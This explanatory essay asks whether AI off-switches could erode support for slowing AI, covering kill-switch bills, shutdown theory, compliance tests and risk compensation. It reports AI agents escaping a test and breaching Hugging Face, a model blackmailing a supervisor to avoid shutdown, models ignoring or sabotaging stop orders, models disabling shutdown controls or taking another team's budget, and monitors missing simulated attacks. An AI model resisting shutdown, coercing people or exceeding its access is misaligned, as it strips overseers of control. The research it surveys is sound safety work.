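# Could credible technical off-switches weaken political support for slowing AI development?

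## What an AI off-switch is and what slowing down means

An AI off-switch is any means of stopping an AI system, or a project to build one, on human command. Unplugging a server is one example, and governments jointly closing the world's largest AI data centres would be another. Slowing AI development means adopting a policy that deliberately delays the building of more capable AI. Some people in government and in AI companies favour both, but the two may work against each other. If people come to believe that someone can always turn off a dangerous AI system, they may see less reason to delay building it.

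The question became a practical one in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. ("Kill switch" is the political and press name for an emergency shutdown capability.) On 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Within two days Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was floating mandatory kill switches, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

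Supporters of the Lieu–Moran bill disagree about what an off-switch implies for the pace of AI development. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On that view, the switch accompanies continued development. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes another supporter, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation: "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch." Taken literally, Carson's rule would hold back any model whose developer cannot supply such a switch. Off-switches can therefore be used to argue for either continuing or delaying development, and engineering alone cannot settle which use will prevail.

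### Four kinds of off-switch

Developers create an AI model by training it, which means using computers to adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, often over weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Frontier models are the most capable models that exist or are in development at a given time.

An off-switch can be a disposition of the model itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must also not deceive them, must repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and must pass the trait on to any systems it builds. Interruptibility is a narrower property of systems that learn from rewards. If interruptions keep cutting such a system off from a reward, it may learn to avoid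 them, for instance by disabling the stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines interruptibility mathematically as learning neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions, and proves that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already meets the definition. Roughly, Q-learning scores an action by the best that could follow it, so an interruption that happened to follow does not lower the score.

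The off-switch belongs to the operator, meaning whoever runs the model. Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, on the simplest version, "You literally unplug a cable." Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares such systems with the emergency shutdown equipment in refineries and chemical plants. It also notes that a switch can block a single internet address, disconnect a single chip or cut off an entire data centre, and that broader cuts stop more unrelated activity. Whoever controls a given switch may not be the company that developed the model.

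Governments can also have the legal power to order a shutdown. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The European Union's AI Act includes a standing power of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although Commission guidance describes technical talks with the company as the first choice. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power in the United States, designed specifically for AI shutdowns. These legal powers rely on the operator's ability to switch off the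 model, so an order to a company that had already lost control of its model might accomplish little.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that advocates a global halt to frontier AI development, uses "off switch" more broadly. In MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance, the term means the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity shut down unsafe AI systems and projects and check that nobody was continuing elsewhere. This would include, for example, close monitoring of the advanced chips that AI development requires. MIRI distinguishes having this capacity from deciding to use it, so governments could build the switch while they still disagreed about a halt. Nobody has built it yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that the world lacks the tools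 to pace frontier progress deliberately and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### Forms of slowing

Proposals to slow AI vary as much as proposals to switch it off. Slowdown proposals differ on whether training would stop and, if so, what would allow it to restart.

| Form | What happens to development | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Training continues, at a rate that leaves time for safety work | Nothing in particular; it is a standing arrangement |
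| Conditional pause | Training continues until a model reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards, then stops | Adequate safeguards |
| Temporary pause | Training of the most capable models stops for a short time | The period runs out, or the immediate danger passes |
| Long-term moratorium | Frontier development stops for years, perhaps decades | Enough scientific understanding to proceed safely |
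| Regulation that delays as a side effect | Training continues, but companies spend time on compliance | The company meets the requirement |

Pacing is the form of slowdown that AI companies discussed most in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that companies take adequate time to align their models (roughly, to make them pursue what people intend) and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei says this does not mean halting model training. He gives two reasons for pacing now. AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach suggested what a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might do. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce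 the risk. He dismisses the calls for a pause that began in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

A conditional pause requires a threshold that people fix in advance. MIRI describes a short-term pause with a much vaguer trigger than a written commitment. In this scenario, an AI disaster serves as a "warning shot" and produces broad agreement to pause, though MIRI concedes that a warning may never come. In its account, the pause could be national or international, and would give time to prepare a moratorium, which would have to be lasting, global and enforceable. The moratorium would still allow many uses of AI, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine.

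Regulation that causes delay only as a side effect is a borderline case of slowing AI development. One example is third-party audits, a subject of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act. If an audit has to precede a release, the release must wait for it. Such rules belong in the list because a politician who has lost interest in slowing AI might show it first by weakening them, long before a vote on any moratorium.

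### Why a switch does not replace a slowdown

A corrigible disposition, an operator's cut-off and a government's shutdown order all apply to a system that already exists, while slowing concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A company can switch off its newest model and keep training the next one. The June directive to Anthropic dealt with access to two finished models and did not affect the company's other models. Similarly, a moratorium on new frontier models would do nothing about a model that is already running and has begun to misbehave. A country could consistently adopt either policy, both or neither.

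The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows how an off-switch differs from slowing down. Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a system down, but the bill does not require them to be able to stop training. It applies to companies that offer their systems to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill may well not cover that breach.

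The exception is the national or international capacity to halt development, which applies to systems that have not yet been built. It is the means of slowing development, so it could hardly substitute for a slowdown. Anyone who argues that off-switches undermine slowing therefore has to specify which kind of off-switch they mean.

How much an off-switch could weaken support for slowing AI development depends on why people support it. People who mainly worry about a system escaping human control have less to fear if a working switch exists. Those who worry about job losses, or about a war between states competing for AI supremacy, have about as much to fear as before, because neither danger depends on an AI resisting shutdown. MIRI's list of catastrophes to avoid includes misuse, war and authoritarian rule as well as loss of control, and Amodei names cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic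 disruption. Amodei's case for pacing also rests on the need for research time, which a shutdown button does not provide.

### Whose behaviour might change, and on what belief

Developers, policymakers and the public could respond differently to an off-switch. Developers could train more powerful systems sooner, or spend less on other precautions. *Pacing the Frontier* states that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a switch might give a company a publicly acceptable reason to yield to that pressure. Policymakers could treat a shutdown requirement as enough to address the danger and drop stricter limits, or they could pass it as a first step towards those limits.

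The public could ask less of its politicians, though this would be hard to see in the polling that advocates cite. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that 81% of voters in the group's own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Voters who want kill switches but no slowdown could agree with that, as could voters who want a moratorium.

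All of these people respond to a switch's perceived reliability, which is how likely they think it is to work when needed. Its actual reliability is how likely it really is to work, and that is low if nobody uses the switch in time, even if the technology is flawless. Somebody has to notice the incident, find out where the system is running, reach whoever controls the right switch and decide to use it, perhaps before the facts are clear. Vermeer told Hall that people have incentives not to use a switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and helps competitors.

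People can easily misjudge what an off-switch can do. Vermeer calls a local cut-off "technically trivial" and a worldwide one almost impossible, and a reader who remembers only the word "trivial" will be far too confident. Judging by present systems can also mislead. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, dismissed the kill-switch debate, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and escape shutdown, and that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Even if Gates is right about present systems, his remark offers no assurance about the later ones that a slowdown would delay.

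Let *p* be the chance that a new system runs out of control, *H* the harm if nobody stops it, and *r* the chance that the switch works in time. If a successful shutdown prevents all of the harm, the expected harm is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. A legislator who believes that *r* is 99% when it is really 90% underestimates the remaining danger by a factor of ten, because 10% of the original danger remains rather than 1%. A legislator who underestimates a reliable switch may instead insist on delays that add little safety. If a legislator judges the switch accurately, some loss of enthusiasm for slowing development may be reasonable. It becomes a mistake when people overestimate the switch or forget the dangers that no switch can address.

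## How far today's off-switches can be trusted

An off-switch works only if the AI system does not interfere with it and people manage to use it in time. Theorists have studied the first condition since at least 2010, mostly using idealised agents that pursue one well-defined goal. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether commercial models stop when told to, and AI companies have begun to describe how their staff would give that order.

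### Why an agent with a goal avoids shutdown

The usual theory treats an agent as a system that takes whichever action it expects to lead to the best outcome, as scored by its utility function. Soares and colleagues argue that, for almost any utility function, the agent can score higher by continuing to run than by shutting down. This incentive requires only a goal that the agent cannot pursue once it is off, not a survival instinct. Guarding the agent does not remove the incentive. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would then have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person.

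Rewarding an agent for shutting down can lead it to prevent the shutdown or to cause it, depending on the size of the reward. Soares and colleagues model this in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for normal operation, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3, and the agent can give up 1 point to guarantee that they press it or that they don't. If the agent gets 4 points for shutdown, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points if it doesn't interfere and 9 if it prevents the press, so it prevents it. If it gets 15 points for shutdown, it expects 11.5 points if it doesn't interfere and 14 if it causes the press, so it causes it. An agent that is rewarded too much for shutdown and cannot reach its own button might even do something harmful so that the programmers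 press it.

Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to the button by setting the reward so that it expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues examine a version that recalculates the reward after every action. The resulting agent will not give up any reward to change the chance of a press, as the designers intended, but it also will not give up any to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button.

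Another flaw in this design is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that earns the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average, but the agent could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, it then counts only the heads outcome, values the plan at 10 points and builds the arm. With higher stakes, such an agent might take extreme gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. In 2015 Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution.

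### What safe interruptibility guarantees

Orseau and Armstrong study the narrower problem of what a learning system learns from being interrupted. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers would rather it worked outside.

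A safely interruptible system may pick up such a bias at first, but in the long run it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment, in which every situation can be reached from every other, and a learner that keeps trying every action. Interruptions must also have some chance of failing at the start, though the probability that they take effect can rise towards 1. A similar method called Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because it scores an action by what the robot did next, including anything the operator forced it to do. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

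"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its guarantee can be extended to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of learning a score for each action. Much of the reward-based training that companies now give language models uses these methods. The guarantee also assumes that the designers have written a correct reward, and it covers only what a system learns by trial and error, whereas a language model can read about off-switches and reason about them before anyone has interrupted it.

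### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0.

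On average, then, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Without the human, the best it can do is max(E[*U*], 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, which gives

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The robot therefore never loses by letting the human control the switch, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the bad case.

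The result depends on the human choosing well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls to 2 once *e* reaches 0.4. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure of its action would defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off-switch. That is sensible, but the same reasoning is a cause for worry with any AI system that becomes, or merely calculates that it is, a much better judge than its operators.

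Real operators also know less than the human in the game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* gives the AI private information and finds that the AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Letting the two communicate improves their joint result, but if they can exchange only a little information, the AI may defer less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn about *U* might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Designers could make the robot less certain about *U*, but that makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

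The hardest assumption to meet seems to be that the robot aims to benefit the human. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty, because an agent can be unsure how to reach a badly specified goal without doubting the goal itself. Their example is an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

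### Thornley's theorems and later proposals

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, including some that no utility function describes. Under the first theorem's six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. ("Prefers" here describes how an agent acts and doesn't imply feelings.) The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and is indifferent to tampering in itself.

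The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one of these preferences. Imagine an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to shift the odds of shutdown. According to the third theorem, an agent willing to give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

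These theorems do not rule out a useful agent that leaves its button alone, although they are often read as impossibility results. They imply that such an agent must break at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley examines each condition and finds none where training an agent to break it would be both clearly feasible and clearly helpful. Training an agent to dislike tampering sounds promising, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough.

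The proposal that Thornley and others have since developed drops the condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such agents forgo large rewards. Even if a long run offers a hundred times as many coins as a short one, the agent still takes the short one about half the time, so a company might hesitate to sell it.

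*Shutdown-seeking AI (2024)* proposes making shutdown the agent's final goal, so that an agent able to escape human control would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* adds an explicit shutdown instruction to a game in which the AI serves a human's preferences, and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task.

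Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems apply to the case people fear most, in which an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and someone tells it to stop. The request suggests that people have seen a danger, so an agent with some regard for human wishes would take it seriously, much as a dog drops something disgusting on command even though it would rather eat it. This seems right for agents that have such regard. Pessimists do have to argue that a dangerous AI would lack it, but Thorstad does not show that training reliably produces it.

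### What tests on real models have found

In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In other early tests, models often sabotaged a shutdown that interrupted a series of maths problems, but the instructions may have been unclear. According to Thorstad, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

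*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, was designed to remove that ambiguity. It took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted an order to stop at various points, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its trusted operator. The test ran 63,000 trials on seven models, with six kinds of order, ranging from a plain request to stop to a warning about an emergency elsewhere. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on software bug-fixing, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7% on the command-line tasks, for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

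Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid stop orders in files and query results that the models read during a task. The correct response was to ignore these orders. The table gives their results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped on a planted order |
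|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily stops for its operator may also stop for a stranger if it can't check who is giving the order. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted order, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones until it could verify them. Better engineering around the model fixed most of this, which is encouraging for anyone building an off-switch.

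It did not prevent every failure. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the stop order was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks more like excessive commitment to a task than a wish to survive, but the theory does not depend on such a wish.

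*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested a broader set of shortcuts by giving ten models realistic office-style computing jobs where it could help to break a rule, for example by disabling a shutdown control or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but this is not a rate of shutdown resistance, because only some of the jobs involved shutdown. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the legitimate way to finish the job raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the job's importance had no comparable effect.

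These numbers are less reassuring when many agents are running. If 1% of agents ignore an order, an operator who tells a thousand of them to stop should expect about ten to carry on. The operator could then cut the power, which does not require the agents' cooperation. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether models would interfere with a power cut, and their seven models did not include the strongest on the market by December 2026. Thorstad points out about the earlier experiments that ignoring an interruption to a harmless task is weak evidence of what an AI would do when a catastrophe was at stake. The same reasoning applies to obedience, so a model that stops a harmless task when told to has given only weak evidence that it is safe.

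### From the alarm to the shutdown

An operator can order a stop only after someone notices a problem. OpenAI overhauled its procedure after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

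Under this rule, staff need a reason to let an agent continue, which partly counters the commercial reluctance to use a switch. Thirty minutes is still a long time for software that can take many actions a minute, and OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would save time but cause more mistaken shutdowns, because nobody would check for a false alarm first.

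Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors notice trouble at all. According to Axios, the company's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic built these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure the share of ordinary incidents that a monitor would miss. They do show why detection matters to *r*, the chance that a switch works in time. If monitors notice half of all dangerous incidents and nobody notices the rest, *r* cannot exceed 50%, however good the switch is.

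Once staff know about an incident, they have to pick the right switch. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible interventions by level, from chips and data centres to software and the network, and call whoever has technical control at each level the "intervention owner". The right level depends on the incident. If a malicious customer is using a commercial model, the company can block the customer's internet address or withdraw access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once, by owners who have never worked together. Officials would have to find out where the incident originates, who controls the right switch, which intervention is the least disruptive and how to verify that it worked.

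Tracing an intrusion to the AI agents behind it can take days. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face, the victim of July's intrusion, used its own switch to stop it without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

### Hinton's objection

*Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told CNN in September 2026 that a kill switch will not work in the long run. He has put the odds of AI eventually wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to the article. He could be right about the switch for a reason illustrated by the off-switch game: as AI systems come to judge most matters better than their operators do, even a well-meaning system has less reason to defer to them. A system with other goals would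 lack that reason from the start, and greater ability would give it more ways to act on its own.

One reply is that a switch can be useful even if it won't work for ever. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall in an interview published the same week that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. This is compatible with Hinton's view, which was about the future.

Thorstad's reply goes further by challenging the assumption that more capable systems will resist shutdown. If they have learned to respect human requests, they may keep doing so as they improve, and the switch would work because they didn't resist it. People would then be relying much more on the system's disposition than on the switch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company is developing automatic shut-off systems. Those could address the complaint that people react too slowly, but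 they would not address Hinton's objection if the AI system can defeat them too.

Perez considers failures normal in complex, tightly connected systems, so he wants the law to require both an off-switch and safeguards in case it fails. His position largely concedes Hinton's point.

### What would make a switch credible

Before trusting a developer's off-switch, a legislator could ask how often the developer has tested it and how often it failed. By a standard rule of thumb, if a switch works in every one of *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. Even then, the rate holds only for conditions like those in the trials. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 failed in 0.0% of 3,000 tests with a signature check and 23% of 300 tests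 without one. Developers should therefore publish the test conditions along with the failure rate, and let outside testers change those conditions.

The switch also needs a named operator with the authority to use it, and a deputy for when that person is asleep. Perez illustrates the problem with an escalator stop button that anyone could press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. Responsibility for stopping an AI system is often less clear. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element, such as the authority to act,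 while cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical capacity.

Drills would test the people and the equipment together. An unannounced, timed drill could begin with a simulated alarm and end only when someone had confirmed that every copy of the model had stopped. The questions that Feldgoise and colleagues list would serve as a script. Operators would also learn how much unrelated activity a shutdown interrupts, which they need to know before they can use a switch with confidence. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies have no chance of making a kill switch work unless they already have the right policies in place.

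A plan for restarting matters too, because people may hesitate to shut a system down if they don't know how to bring it back. After the June directive to Anthropic, the company trained a new safeguard against the weakness that had prompted the order, and access returned in stages by 1 July. According to Perez, existing rules barely cover restarting. He examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve and when operation could resume.

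The hardest requirement is to stop copies outside the developer's control. A developer can switch off its own servers, but not a stolen model or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Only the owners of the computers, chips or networks those copies use can stop them, and only if they know which machines to look at. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at each place where that is possible, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. Until something like that exists, a developer's reliability figure describes only the copies it controls. For a copy on an unknown machine, *r* may be close to zero.

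## Risk compensation, moral hazard and political crowding-out

The chance that a switch works in time, *r*, measures the switch's benefit only if everyone behaves as they would have without it, and they may not. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a company with an emergency stop may train a model it otherwise wouldn't. Researchers have studied such reactions for decades, mostly in road safety. Three of these reactions are relevant to AI off-switches, and they involve different people with different motives.

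### Who changes behaviour, why, and who pays

Risk compensation occurs when people protected by a safety measure feel safer and behave less cautiously, which cancels some of its benefit. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that this need not leave them worse off. A driver who gets better brakes and speeds up a little may arrive sooner and still be safer than before, but a pedestrian, who gains nothing from the faster driving, may be in more danger.

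Moral hazard occurs when someone takes more risk because others bear part of the cost. Vrolix traces the idea in economics to Arrow (1963) and Pauly (1968). The standard example is car insurance. The insurer cannot watch how its customers drive, so a customer whose policy will pay for a crash has less reason to avoid one, even if they judge the danger exactly as before. (Economists also use the term for customers who file more claims after an accident, which has little to do with safety.)

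Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by five percentage points. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage buys it. A company with only $30 million in assets can't pay more than that, so the precaution saves it at most $1.5 million and it doesn't buy it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this condition judgment-proofness, and also describes "charity hazard", in which a company counts on a government bailout. Neither requires an insurance policy. An insurer can even make companies more careful by charging risky customers more, making them bear part of the loss, or refusing to cover those who skip precautions.

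Political crowding-out occurs when the prospect of one remedy reduces support for another, usually more burdensome, remedy. The people who change their behaviour are voters, officials and legislators, who are choosing rules for others to follow. If they choose badly, people who wanted the second remedy all along also bear the consequences.

| Effect | Who changes behaviour | Why | Who pays if things go wrong |
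|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | The person or company that the measure protects | They feel safer | They do, and often bystanders too |
| Moral hazard | Anyone who can pass on part of a loss | The loss falls partly on others | Insurers, taxpayers or victims |
| Political crowding-out | Voters, officials and legislators | One remedy makes another seem less necessary | The public |

Moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do less good afterwards, can look much like crowding-out. A senator who votes for a kill switch and then skips the vote on a delay, feeling that one vote for AI safety was enough, is engaging in moral licensing even if the senator thinks AI is as dangerous as ever. Crowding-out requires no good deed and can begin as soon as people expect a remedy. Learning that the switch did not work should reduce crowding-out but might not reduce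 licensing.

A first safe act can also lead to a second. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who chose their own safety target and then also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. They attribute this to the drivers' sense of having chosen freely. A legislator who has backed one AI safety measure by choice might likewise become more willing to back another.

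Exaggerated safety claims are a source of false beliefs, so they are distinct from the three effects, which are reactions to beliefs, whether true or false. People can also become overconfident without exaggerated claims. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) recounts a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. After adjusting for heavier foot traffic, the rate on the painted crossings was still about twice as high. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful.

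### Measuring the offset

The offset is the share of a safety measure's benefit that changed behaviour cancels:

offset = 1 − (realised benefit ÷ expected benefit).

The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people react to it, where the expected benefit is what the measure would achieve if nobody reacted. If engineers expect a new brake to prevent 100 deaths a year but it prevents only 70 because people drive faster, the offset is 30%. If it prevents none, the offset is 100%. If deaths rise by 20, the offset is 120% and the brake has done net harm. The offset is negative when a measure makes people more careful and saves more lives than expected.

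For an off-switch, the offset depends heavily on how reliable the switch actually is. If a system has an expected harm of 100 units without a switch, a switch that works 90% of the time reduces this to 10, a benefit of 90. If the developer then feels safe enough to build a system that is twice as likely to run out of control, the expected harm rises to 20 and the benefit falls to 80, so the added risk offsets about 11% of the original benefit.

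A switch that works only half the time cuts expected harm from 100 to 50. The same doubling of the danger brings it back to 100, an offset of 100%. If the switch were any less reliable, the developer's reaction would leave the world worse off than having no switch. A given loss of caution therefore does little harm when the switch is reliable, but a great deal when people have only been persuaded that it is.

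### Peltzman's claim of a full offset

In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of these rules using US accident data from 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix, he projected accident rates forward from the years before regulation, allowing for drivers' incomes, speeds, alcohol use and other factors, and compared the projection with the actual rates.

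Peltzman concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which would be an offset of about 100%. He also found that some of the deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents damaging property had increased. He explained that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", such as speed and thrills. A padded dashboard makes intense driving less dangerous, so they do more of it. This theory doesn't imply that the offset must be complete. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) described the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

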